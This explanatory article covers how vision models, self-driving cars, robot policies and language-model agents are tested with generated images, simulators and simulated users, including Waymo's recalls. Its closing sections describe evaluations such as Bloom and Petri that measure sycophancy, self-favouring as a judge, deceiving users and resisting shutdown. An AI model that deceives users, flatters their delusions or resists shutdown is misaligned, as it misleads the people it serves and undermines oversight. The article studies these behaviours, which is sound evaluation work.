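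The conditions were also favourable, because Leclerc and colleagues had modelled the room for this experiment and adjusted the objects' surfaces by hand to look more realistic. The check supports findings from rendered images of objects in a carefully copied room. It gives less reason to trust results from images with downloaded backgrounds that nobody compared with a real place.

### Proposing and testing explanations with generated images

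Rendering can vary only what somebody has modelled. *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* (Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann, 2026) compares rendering with generative models as sources of training data, and the trade-off it describes also applies to tests. A renderer's labels are exact because the program placed every object. Generative models can imitate the look of real pictures without anyone modelling it, but they sometimes invent things, and their labels are only approximate.

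Because these models take instructions in words, a tester can check a guess about a failure by describing the pictures that should cause it. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) automates both the guessing and the checking. A text-to-image model generates many pictures for a label, and a classifier sorts them. A captioning model describes the pictures that the classifier gets wrong, and the text-to-image model makes new pictures from these captions. If the classifier fails much more often than usual on the pictures made from a caption, that caption describes a failure mode.

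The new pictures are essential because any small group of errors has something in common. Suppose a classifier fails on 3% of generated pictures of flies, and six of the failures show a fly on a flower. Those six suggest an explanation but can't confirm it. If the classifier then fails on 60 of 200 new pictures of flies on flowers, the rate is 30%, ten times the usual one, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The generator might still be drawing flies on flowers badly, so Wiles and colleagues repeated their tests with other generators and with real pictures from Google Image Search, and found the same failures.

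### Editing one detail of a real photograph

A tester can also start from a real photograph and have a generative model change one detail. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) did this with 50 photographs from each of 15 ImageNet classes chosen because classifiers are known to rely on the surroundings to recognise them. One model writes a caption for the photograph. A language model then changes one aspect of the caption, which may be the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium (such as from a photo to a sculpture). A filter discards edits that come too close to the label, such as replacing "dog" with "cat" in a picture labelled "dog". An image generator then redraws the photograph to fit the new caption, using an editing technique that keeps the rest of the picture as similar as possible. Finally, an automatic check removes pictures where the visual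 change does not match the change in the caption.

One edit changed the huskies pulling a sled to schnauzers, and a ResNet-50 that had recognised the dog sled no longer did. Across all edited pictures, accuracy fell by 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the classifier, and background changes had the largest effect. When Prabhu and colleagues had the generator redraw the photographs without any edit, accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points, so redrawing alone did not cause the drop.

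They next asked 15 people to judge 50 of the edited pictures. On a scale from 1 to 5, the pictures averaged 4.2 for realism and 3.7 for whether the edit had succeeded. The original label was still plausible in 95% of cases. In one of the mistakes they describe, the generator had turned the typewriter in a picture labelled "space bar" into a stapler. A classifier that correctly sees no space bar in that picture is marked wrong, which is the characteristic false finding of generated tests.

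Prabhu and colleagues consider such cases too rare to matter much, but 5% is not small compared with a drop of 4 to 8 points. Write ℓ for the share of pictures that no longer match their label. In the worst case, the classifier counts as wrong on all of them, and its accuracy on the remaining, valid pictures is

accuracy on valid pictures = measured accuracy / (1 − ℓ)

With ℓ = 5%, the drops shrink considerably:

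| Classifier | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edited pictures | Reported drop | Drop if 5% lost their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86% | 74.01% | 5.8 points | 2.0 points |
| ViT-B | 85.42% | 79.00% | 6.4 points | 2.3 points |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42% | 81.18% | 4.2 points | 0.0 points |
| CLIP | 56.25% | 48.27% | 8.0 points | 5.4 points |

The true drops probably lie between the last two columns, since a classifier may still answer "space bar" because of other clues in the picture. But a 5% share of bad labels in a sample of only 50 pictures is compatible with a true share of about 1% to 15%, and at 15%, bad labels could account for the entire drop in all four classifiers. The experiment shows convincingly that particular edits can change a classifier's answer, but it is much weaker evidence for how much accuracy falls on average.

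### When the search collects bad labels

Bad labels do more damage when testers keep only the pictures that a model gets wrong. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to draw 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, from prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field". CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, recognised about 94% to 96% of the generated objects but only 75% of those in ImageNet's real photographs, possibly because generators tend to draw objects large, centred and typical. To make the test hard, Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures that four chosen models all got wrong.

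Suppose that 2% of the generated pictures do not show the object in the prompt. If the measured error rate is 5%, these pictures would make up 40% of the errors. Selecting only the pictures that four models all get wrong would raise that share, because all four will get a picture wrong if the object is missing, but only some may get it wrong if it is merely difficult. Genuine errors make up the other 3% of all pictures. If all four models share a quarter of these, the selected set would consist of the 2% that are mislabelled and the 0.75% that are genuine errors, so about 73% of the supposedly hard pictures would be mislabelled.

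People therefore have to check the selected pictures. Graduate students first removed unsuitable ones, then 679 online workers judged the labels and reached 91.09% agreement. The final set has 4,835 pictures. Even if every disagreement meant a bad label, bad labels would explain a loss of at most about nine points. ResNet-101's accuracy was 55 points lower than on ImageNet, so bad labels can't explain most of that drop. LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, lost 17 points, and bad labels could explain about half of that.

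Scores on ImageNet-D are low largely because of how its images were selected. When Zhang and colleagues selected real ImageNet photographs in the same way, the three models they compared did even worse on those than on the generated pictures. The vision-language models also had an easier task than the ordinary classifiers, because they only had to choose between the correct name and the wrong name that CLIP ranked highest. Guessing would give 50%. The original LLaVA scored 49.65%, and LLaVA-NeXT, a newer version, scored 64.76%, against 85.83% on ImageNet. Testers can use such a set to compare models or look for causes of failure, but not to estimate how often models fail.

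### Estimating the share of false findings

*Dataset Interfaces* (2023) requires a generated picture to show both the named object and the intended change. If the prompt is "a dog on a beach", a picture without a dog can produce a false failure, and one without a beach can produce a false pass because the classifier was not tested on a beach scene. In the LANCE study, edits that change the background had the lowest success rating, 3.3 out of 5, so some classifiers may have passed tests in which the generator had not made the intended change properly.

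A tester should therefore sample failures and passes separately. For the failures, people look at a random sample without seeing the classifier's answer, and say whether the named object is there. Suppose that 60 of 200 sampled failures have a bad label. The estimated share is 30%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 · √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 0.06

or six percentage points. Of 1,000 failures, roughly 640 to 760 are then genuine. A sample drawn from all generated pictures would be much less informative, because most of them are passes. For the passes, the question is whether the intended change is visible. Mixing in a few pictures with known answers, as Zhang and colleagues did, reveals which of the checkers are careless.

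The share also depends on what the prompts ask for. *FineGRAIN* (2025) sorts the ways text-to-image models depart from their prompts into 27 failure modes. Its researchers wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each mode, gave them to five generators, and had a person label every picture. They wrote the prompts to provoke mistakes, so the error rates would be too high for ordinary prompts. But they illustrate why a tester shouldn't apply a share measured on simple backgrounds to harder prompts.

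Testers can avoid assumed labels by searching for real pictures and judging the model's answers themselves. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for this called AdaVision. The user types a topic such as "stop sign", and the tool retrieves matching pictures from a collection of five billion web pictures. The user marks some of the model's answers as right or wrong, or the picture as off-topic, and the tool looks for more pictures that resemble the failures. The language model GPT-3 suggests further topics. In a study, 40 participants found nearly twice as many failures this way as with a plain search, including stop signs that Google's object detector missed because snow covered part of them. The method requires human labour and can find only photographs that are already online.

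*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains a questioner by trial and error to find questions about pictures that a given vision-language model answers wrongly. A second vision-language model checks the answers. The questioner found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative, and probed 11 skills that none of the other methods did. Automated search can therefore still find failures in current models, if the checker is right about them. But training rewards the questioner whenever the checker marks an answer wrong, even if the answer is correct. The questioner's lead is only 17 failures, so people would have to read a sample from both methods to find out how much of that lead is real.

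## Simulating roads and robots, and checking the results against the physical world

To find a failure such as the Cruise car's decision to pull over, testers need a simulator rather than still pictures. The simulator must compute the consequences of each action and feed them back to the software, which then acts again.

### Inside a driving simulator

A driving simulator holds a description of the *scene*, meaning the road, buildings, signs, weather and light. It repeats a cycle many times per simulated second. Sensor models calculate what the car's cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, would record. The system under test uses these readings to decide how to steer and brake. A physics model then calculates how the car moves, given its weight and the grip of its tyres, while other models move the pedestrians and other vehicles. The next cycle starts from the changed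 scene.

Testers sometimes leave out the sensor models and give the driving software a list of objects and their positions. This saves a lot of computing, but the tests can't reveal any failure that starts with a misread sensor. If a simulator had given Cruise's software the correct object and point of impact, the test would have missed the misclassified impact.

The easiest way to simulate other road users is to replay a recorded drive, so that every vehicle follows its recorded path. This works only as long as the system under test drives much as the recorded car did. Suppose a van followed the recorded car at a distance of 20 metres, both travelling at 15 metres per second, and the new software brakes at 5 metres per second squared where the recorded car drove on. The replayed van keeps its speed, so the gap shrinks by ½ · 5 · t² metres in t seconds, and the van hits the car after 2.8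 seconds. A real driver who reacted after one second and braked equally hard would have stopped five metres behind the car. The simulated crash is a false finding, and it counts against software that may have braked for a good reason.

Testers can avoid this by modelling how other road users react, but those models have to be accurate. A simulated van driver who always brakes within 0.2 seconds would stop with 17 metres to spare, so the test would miss that a real driver who was looking at a phone and took 1.5 seconds to brake would hit the car.

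### Engines, reconstructions and learned world models

Developers can build the surroundings by hand in a *physics engine*, software that calculates motion and contact from stated shapes, masses and friction. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, did this for robot arms that pick up cans and open drawers, and called the result SIMPLER. They took common objects from a public library of 3D models, scanned others, and built the cabinet by hand, which took the most work. To estimate an object's density, they asked GPT-4 or searched Google for the usual density of its material. On a consumer graphics card, a simulated environment ran seven times as fast as the real test. A tester who doubts an assumption can change it, for instance by doubling the friction, and rerun the test.

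A *reconstruction* starts from a recorded drive. One common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a street as a huge number of small coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded pictures, so the result looks like the real street. But if the simulated car takes a very different route from the recorded one, its cameras point at surfaces that the original drive didn't record, and the picture breaks down. Waymo (2026) pointed this out when it announced its own simulator in February.

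That simulator is a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what an environment will show next. Nobody enters friction or mass into it, and its physics is whatever it picked up from its training videos. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) sets out how such a model takes the place of the real environment in a robot test. In simplified form, with o for what the cameras show, l for the instruction, π for the program that controls the robot and M for the world model, each step is

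a_t = π(o_t, l), then o_{t+1} = M(o_t, a_t)

The program chooses an action, the model predicts the next picture, and the program acts on that picture. Because each prediction becomes the input for the next one, errors can build up. At ten pictures per second, a 30-second scene takes 300 predictions in a row.

### The Waymo World Model

Waymo built its simulator on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. After further training, the model can produce lidar readings as well as camera images. According to Waymo, most simulators in the industry learn only from a company's own driving data, whereas this one can show situations that Waymo's cars have never recorded. These include a tornado, a raging fire, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

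Engineers can control the model in three ways. *Driving action control* changes what the car does, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead where it had yielded. *Scene layout control* changes the roads, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users. *Language control* takes written instructions, which can turn noon into night, add fog, or describe a whole new scene. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with lidar. Waymo considers this its most realistic mode because it starts from actual footage. The model still has to predict the lidar readings, though, since a dashcam doesn't measure distance.

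The announcement includes many videos but no benchmark results. It doesn't compare simulated lidar with real lidar, or the car's behaviour in simulated scenes with its behaviour in the same real ones. For the rarest scenes, such a comparison is hardly possible, because nobody has recorded a Waymo car encountering a tornado. Waymo could check the model on rain and fog, but it would need separate support for the claim that the model is also accurate for tornadoes.

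Waymo also mentions billions of miles in virtual worlds, alongside nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads. The virtual miles aren't comparable to the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for measuring a death rate, because rare events such as wrong-way drivers and elephants occur far more often in the simulator than on real roads.

### Comparing simulated with real success rates

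Robot-arm researchers have published comparisons of simulated and real-world results, which are missing for the Waymo World Model. They usually test a *policy*, a learned program that turns camera images and an instruction such as "close the drawer" into movements. They run several policies on the same tasks in the simulator and on a real robot, then compare the success rates.

Here are invented results for five policies and two simulators:

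| Policy | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| D | 45% | 35% | 30% |
| E | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The usual measure is the *Pearson correlation* r. With Rᵢ for the real success rate of policy i, Sᵢ for the simulated one, and a bar for the average over all policies, it is

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

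The correlation r is 1 if the simulated rates rise in a straight line with the real ones. It is 0.2105 / √(0.262 × 0.177) ≈ 0.98 for Simulator 1 and 0.90 for Simulator 2.

Developers often only want to know which policy is better, and for that a straight line isn't necessary. Each simulator puts one pair of neighbours in the wrong order. Simulator 1 swaps C and D, which are almost equally good in reality, while Simulator 2 swaps A and B, which are 20 percentage points apart. An ordinary rank correlation (Spearman's) gives both simulators 0.9, because it ignores the size of the difference. Li and colleagues therefore proposed the *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV. If the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, the violation is their real difference |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, and otherwise it is zero. The MMRV takes each policy's largest violation and averages these over all policies:

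Simulator 1: (0 + 0 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0) / 5 = 0.02

Simulator 2: (0.20 + 0.20 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.08

Lower is better, so a developer who wants to pick the best policy should use Simulator 1.

Neither r nor MMRV measures whether the simulated success rates match the real ones. A simulator that halved every success rate would still get a perfect r of 1 and a perfect MMRV of 0. It would be good enough for choosing between policies, but not for estimating a failure probability. The two simulators understate success by 13 percentage points on average, and the best policy fails 40% of the time in Simulator 1 but only 20% of the time in reality.

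The correlation also depends on which policies the researchers include. Without the best and worst policies, Simulator 1's r drops from 0.98 to 0.84. The real results are also noisy. With 50 real runs per policy, the difference between C and D has a standard error of about 10 points, so Simulator 1 might well rank them correctly.

### What SIMPLER got right

Li and colleagues tested policies trained on real data, in about 1,500 runs overall. For the main comparison, they ranked six policies on three kinds of task (picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing drawers) and averaged the scores:

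| Way of ranking the policies | MMRV | Pearson r |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded actions | 0.375 | 0.308 |
| Simulator with widely varied appearance | 0.143 | 0.778 |
| Simulator matched to the real appearance | 0.056 | 0.924 |

The first row is the test that needs no simulator, which measures how closely a policy's proposed movements match those in recorded demonstrations it was not trained on. This was a poor guide to success on the real robot. A policy can be close to the recording at every step and still knock the can over, after which the recording no longer helps.

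The method in the second row is adapted from domain randomisation, a training technique that varies a simulator's appearance widely. For testing, it worked less well than making the simulator look like the actual laboratory. To match the laboratory, Li and colleagues put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm. Matching only some of these could be worse than matching none. On the drawer tasks, the MMRV was 0.087 with nothing matched, 0.050 with everything matched, and 0.142 with the background and drawer matched but not the arm. They suspect that policies handle an inconsistent picture worse than a uniformly artificial one.

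The simulated arm also had to move like the real one. With the real controllers' stiffness and damping values, it missed the can when it repeated movements that had worked in reality. Li and colleagues replayed recorded movements and adjusted both values by simulated annealing until the arm followed the real path more closely. When they deliberately worsened the values, the MMRV on the can task rose from 0.031 to between 0.07 and 0.10.

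The study's most convincing result is that the simulator revealed a weakness the researchers didn't know about, which then appeared on the real robot. In the simulator, a policy called Octo-Base never succeeded with the arm's original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the adjusted versions. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the arm's colours. When Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance dropped more than RT-1-X's.

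Still, the six policies included one from the very start of its training, which widens the range of success rates and makes a high correlation easier to get. Even with everything matched, simulated and real success rates on the drawer tasks differed by 13.6 percentage points on average. Li and colleagues say they wanted to rank policies reliably, not replace real tests.

### Testing robots inside predicted videos

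Building SIMPLER took a lot of manual work for a few tasks, so researchers have since tried learned world models instead. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) ran policies inside a model that predicts video and used a vision-language model to judge whether they succeeded. This method ranked the policies correctly. The video model also predicted arm movements close to the real ones, but it had trouble with objects that the arm touched, which matters because most of the tasks involve touching objects.

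*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (October 2026) reports the best figures so far. It compared six policies in 90 matched sessions each, with GPT-5 judging the generated videos. The correlation with the real success rates was 0.983, and the MMRV was 0.002. An MMRV that low is about what results when the simulator gives equal scores to two policies whose real results differ by one session out of 90.

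However, the researchers gave this model the first picture and the actions that the policy had already carried out in reality, and the model predicted the rest of the video. The policies did not act on the predicted pictures. This makes the task easier, because the recorded actions already reflect what happened. An arm that has dropped a cup may go back for it, and the model can use that movement to predict the drop. If a policy chose its actions from the predicted pictures, an error in the pictures could immediately lead it to choose the wrong ones. The study is good evidence that the model can predict the results of a given series of movements, but it doesn't show how well the model would work with a policy that responds to its predictions.

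Other results from 2026 are more mixed. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between simulated and real success rates, from 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy. With 20 runs, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, so some of the disagreement may come from the real tests. *PlayWorld* also compares how the policies failed, and found that the mix of failure modes in the predicted videos was broadly similar to the real one. This comparison is more useful for finding failures than another correlation, because two simulators can produce the same success rate with failures in entirely different runs.

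Speeding up a simulator can also flip its ranking of policies. Video models of this kind refine each prediction in several steps, and using fewer steps makes the simulation faster. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) describes a test of three policies on 17 tasks. With two steps, some of the world models ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA is better on the real robot. Other world models kept the right order with two steps, so a developer who speeds up a simulator has to compare its ranking with real runs again.

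The most worrying errors make policies look better than they are. Both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks easier than they really were, though with three policies and five real runs per task this is thin evidence. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a larger test, with 240 action sequences from four policies, and gives the reason. After a failed grasp, ordinary world models often showed the robot completing the task anyway. The fitted line for these models was

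predicted success = 0.919 · true success + 0.087

so a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed in nearly 9% of runs. The researchers' own model brought the average error down from 12.9 to 7.1 points and removed most of the bias. They took the true outcomes from a conventional simulator, so the result still needs confirming on real robots. It is plausible, however, that a model trained mostly on successful demonstrations would learn that grasps succeed, and this is exactly the wrong habit for a simulator whose purpose is to find failures.

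### Standing water and closed lanes

On April 20, 2026, two months after Waymo showed its flooded cul-de-sac, an empty Waymo car came to a real flood on a road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The car detected the water as potentially impassable, slowed down and drove on. Waymo described the incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it submitted in May to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems.

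Waymo had no new software ready. On the day of the incident, it used weather-based controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places where fast roads were more likely to be flooded. These restrictions evidently did not keep every car out of floodwater. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, SFist (2026) reported.

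The second recall concerned roadworks. On April 11 and 19, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp and into planned freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The recall covered 3,871 systems, and by June 29 Waymo had installed new software in all its driverless cars.

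The new software did not end the problem. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that at least eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and that three more did so a few days after Waymo made another change. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo filed another recall on November 19 and was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

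The recall reports contain no mention of simulation, so they don't support the conclusion that the simulations were useless. Waymo may not have simulated these situations at all, or the simulated cars may have behaved better than the real ones. Waymo may also have seen the failure in simulation and thought it too rare to matter, or the failure check may have counted a car that slowed down for water as having passed. Each of these would call for a different improvement, and an outsider can't tell which happened. The reports also don't show how many other failures Waymo found in simulation and repaired before they happened on the road, since those wouldn't have led to recalls.

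The flood case shows that being able to generate a scene is very different from having tested for the failure. The car detected the water, and the fault was in what it decided to do next. The recall also concerned faster roads, while the one published flood scene is set in a cul-de-sac, where cars drive slowly. In covering array terms, that scene misses the combination that mattered, which was standing water with a high speed limit. Waymo may have simulated floods on faster roads without publishing them.

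The construction zones are harder to excuse as rare events, because cones and closed ramps are common on American freeways and the zones in Phoenix were planned in advance. One cause Waymo gave is a conflict between two things a car should avoid, so the cars could have passed every test that had a construction zone and no other hazard nearby. Seven of the cars went wrong on the same day, probably through the same failure mode. A single accurate simulation of that site might have exposed it before the first car arrived.

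### What regulators ask of a virtual test

California will review the freeway ban when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A developer would want to produce some of this evidence in simulation, because it can't safely test unproven software around road workers. The regulator would then have to decide whether the simulated results are reliable evidence of how the cars behave on real roads.

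The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. Under it, a manufacturer may use virtual tests if its simulation software passes a *credibility assessment* of five properties. *Capability* is what the simulation can do and what risks come with relying on it. *Accuracy* is how well it reproduces real measurements, and *correctness* is whether its data and algorithms are sound. *Usability* concerns the training and experience of the people who run it. *Fitness for purpose* is whether it suits the automated driving system and its operational design domain.

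The manufacturer has to describe the whole chain of simulation tools, including its assumptions and known limits, and record where the input data came from. It also has to check the code, check how large the numerical errors are, and find out which inputs affect the results most. It must then compare simulated tests with physical ones, justify the measures and accuracy thresholds it uses, and estimate the remaining uncertainty.

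The thresholds determine which simulated passes can be trusted. Suppose stopping distances in the simulator differ from those on a test track by up to one metre. A simulated car that stops three metres before a pedestrian passes, but one that stops half a metre before the pedestrian does not, because the real car might have hit the person. The tester can again use the robustness margin from signal temporal logic, requiring it to be larger than the simulator's error.

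A correlation of 0.98 would not be enough for this kind of assessment. It could support the claim that one version of the software is better than another, but an approval authority has to know whether a particular version is safe enough. The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules adopted much the same five properties in its guidelines for validating automated driving, as groundwork for a binding regulation.

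Physical tests also check a simulator only under the conditions tested. If a manufacturer ran all its physical tests on dry, open roads, good agreement there gives little reason to trust the simulator on a flooded road. The manufacturer can test other conditions by flooding a track and measuring how the car behaves in 20 centimetres of water, or by closing a lane with cones.

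## Simulating users and tools to test language models

A language model's surroundings are mostly text, which another language model can write, whereas a driving simulator has to calculate light, tyre grip and the reactions of other drivers. The text may be a customer's messages, the contents of a file, a company's rules or the result of a *tool call*. A tool call is a request that the model sends to other software, for instance to look up an order or issue a refund. An *agent* is a model that makes many such calls to complete a task.

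Researchers first used language models to write test questions. Perez, Ringer and colleagues generated 154 datasets this way in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2023), some of them made up of simple yes/no questions. Paid workers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. The questions revealed, for example, that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, a tendency called *sycophancy*. But a fixed question can't show how a model behaves after a user has disagreed with it three times, or when it can use a tool to issue refunds.

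*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system, ToolEmu, in which a language model makes up the results of an agent's tool calls. ToolEmu was meant to expose the risks of agents using tools incorrectly. Its user gives all the necessary information in a single instruction. Real customers leave things out, change their minds and have to approve what the agent proposes, so *τ-bench* includes a simulated user.

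### A simulated customer and a working database

τ-bench tests customer-service agents for an online shop and an airline. The shop has a database of 500 invented customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Its tools are ordinary computer functions, so the same call always has the same effect on the same database. The agent also receives a written policy, under which customers can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. GPT-4 plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see.

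In one task, the simulated customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. In the instruction, she is also in debt, sad and "very brief". At each step, the agent either writes to her or calls a tool, which she cannot see. The run ends when she signals that she has finished, or after 30 actions by the agent.

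The policy allows only one of her two requests, and the return saves $54.04 while the exchange saves $41.64. A program can therefore check the outcome without a judge model. The agent passes only if it has returned the bottle and changed nothing else in the database, and its messages contain both amounts, regardless of what else was said.

This makes scoring fast and objective, but it doesn't catch every failure. An agent would pass even if it returned the bottle without asking Mei Davis for the confirmation that the policy requires. The check also works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome, so it can't be used for vague requests that an agent could reasonably settle in several ways.

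Yao and colleagues had already run each shop task more than 40 times to find ambiguous instructions, but some errors remained. They then read the 40 failures from a further 115 runs and traced four to typing errors or ambiguities in the customer's instruction, rather than to the agent. The simulated customer contributed to other failures. One asked for a less bright lamp and approved the agent's wrong suggestion without checking its features. Yao and colleagues reply that real customers also do this, which is true, but the test can't measure how often they do.

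Removing the policy from the agent's instructions lowered GPT-4o's success rate only from 61.2% to 56.8% in the shop, but from 33.2% to 10.8% at the airline, whose rules are harder to guess. Common sense is enough for most of the shop tasks, so a good score there is weak evidence that an agent follows written rules.

### Succeeding every time

A company whose agent handles a million refunds needs it to succeed every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If it succeeded in c out of n recorded attempts, the estimate for that task is

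pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. An agent with eight successes in ten attempts has a pass^2 of 28/45, or 62%. The more familiar measure *pass@k*, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, would be 98% for the same agent at k = 2. It suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but a customer gets only one attempt.

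GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on average, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had a 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The actual figure is much higher because GPT-4o solved some tasks nearly every time and failed at others much more than 39% of the time. A developer should then look for what the difficult tasks have in common. In the 36 failures that were the agent's fault, for instance, it gave wrong details or information in 55% of cases, made the wrong kind of decision in 25%, and dealt with only part of the request in 19%.

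Later tests keep the basic design of a simulated customer and working tools. *τ²-bench*, a successor described in *MUA-RL* (2025), gives the simulated customer tools as well, since someone who calls technical support may have to change a setting on their own phone. *T1-Bench* (2026) covers tasks such as searching, booking and cancelling, which can involve several services.

### From a description to a hundred conversations

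People had to write and correct every τ-bench task by hand. Bloom, the tool whose judge models Gupta and colleagues compared with human labellers, needs only a description of the behaviour to test and a few settings. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made Bloom. One of its published tests is for *delusional sycophancy*, in which a model confirms and worsens a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of bringing the conversation back to reality. For example, a user may claim to communicate with a pet by telepathy. Gupta and colleagues gave Bloom a definition of the behaviour and two real examples related to health.

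Bloom then works in four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads the definition and the examples, and writes an account of how the behaviour comes about and why it matters. The later stages reuse this account.
2. **Ideation.** A model invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour. For the pet owner, it would describe the situation, the owner's character, the instructions given to the system under test, and what a sycophantic answer might look like.
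3. **Rollout.** Another model plays the owner. It writes the first message, reads the reply and decides what to write next, for up to five turns. In tests with tools, it also invents the results of the tool calls.
4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and a second judge summarises the whole set.

Bloom reports the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues ran three sets of 100 conversations on each of 16 models. Anthropic reported rates of delusional sycophancy from 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.88 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Kimi K2 Thinking at 0.02. Differences this large between these 2025 models are unlikely to be due to chance.

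A set of simulated conversations can amount to fewer separate tests than its size suggests. Bloom has a diversity setting, and at 0.2 a set of 50 conversations consists of ten scenarios with five versions of each. If a model reacts the same way to all five versions, the set is worth little more than ten tests. When Gupta and colleagues repeated scenarios, the scores varied little where the behaviour appeared nearly always or hardly ever, but varied a lot in between, where small differences in the conversation could change the result.

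### Testing Bloom on altered models

Nobody knows how sycophantic a model really is, so Gupta and colleagues couldn't compare Bloom's rates with true ones. Instead, they created failures for Bloom to detect by instructing Claude models to show ten odd traits, or *quirks*. They hid the instruction from the model that played the user and from the judge. For each quirk, Bloom generated 50 conversations with the ordinary model and 50 with the altered one, and repeated this three times.

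Bloom detected nine quirks, including attributing moral worth to objects such as furniture. The altered model did this in about 70% of conversations, while the ordinary model almost never did. The only quirk Bloom did not detect was self-promotion. When the researchers read the self-promotion transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

The experiment shows that Bloom can detect a strong tendency in one model and its absence in another, but not that the rates it reports are accurate. The judge found deference in only about 45% of conversations with the model instructed to defer to users. In the rest, the model may have ignored its instruction, the scenarios may not have given it an opportunity to defer, or the judge may have missed the deference.

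The result also depends heavily on which model plays the user. Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 write scenarios for three quirks, then had four models run the same scenarios. One quirk was a tendency to grow more cheerful over a conversation. When GPT-5 ran the scenarios, the altered model's average score was only about one point above the ordinary model's, compared with about six points for the other three. A developer who had used only GPT-5 would have concluded that the quirk was barely present. A low rate can therefore mean that the simulated user never brought out the behaviour, and a simple way to check for this is to run the scenarios with a second model.

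The model that generates the scenarios can also affect the results. When Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to generate political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while other models wrote more partisan ones. Changing the model that writes the questions could thus change the result of a political bias test, even if the model under test stayed the same.

According to Anthropic's summary of Bloom, rankings of models are more stable than the rates themselves. The figures in the full report, which come from a test of whether four Claude models favour themselves when acting as judges, only partly support this. Gupta and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation. When they varied how much reasoning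 Bloom's own models did, it was only 0.38, a level of agreement that would arise by chance about one time in five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias under nearly all settings, but the order of the other three was much less certain.

### Searching with a conversation that can go back

Bloom needs a named behaviour, so it can't discover one that nobody thought of. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) presents a tool for finding such behaviours. The researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation. One describes a user who believes that their doctor is poisoning them through a drip, but who says nothing clearly implausible. Another language model, the *auditor*, then plays the user, invents tools and their results, and adapts to what the model under test does. A judge model scores each transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user and resisting shutdown, and researchers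 read the most worrying ones.

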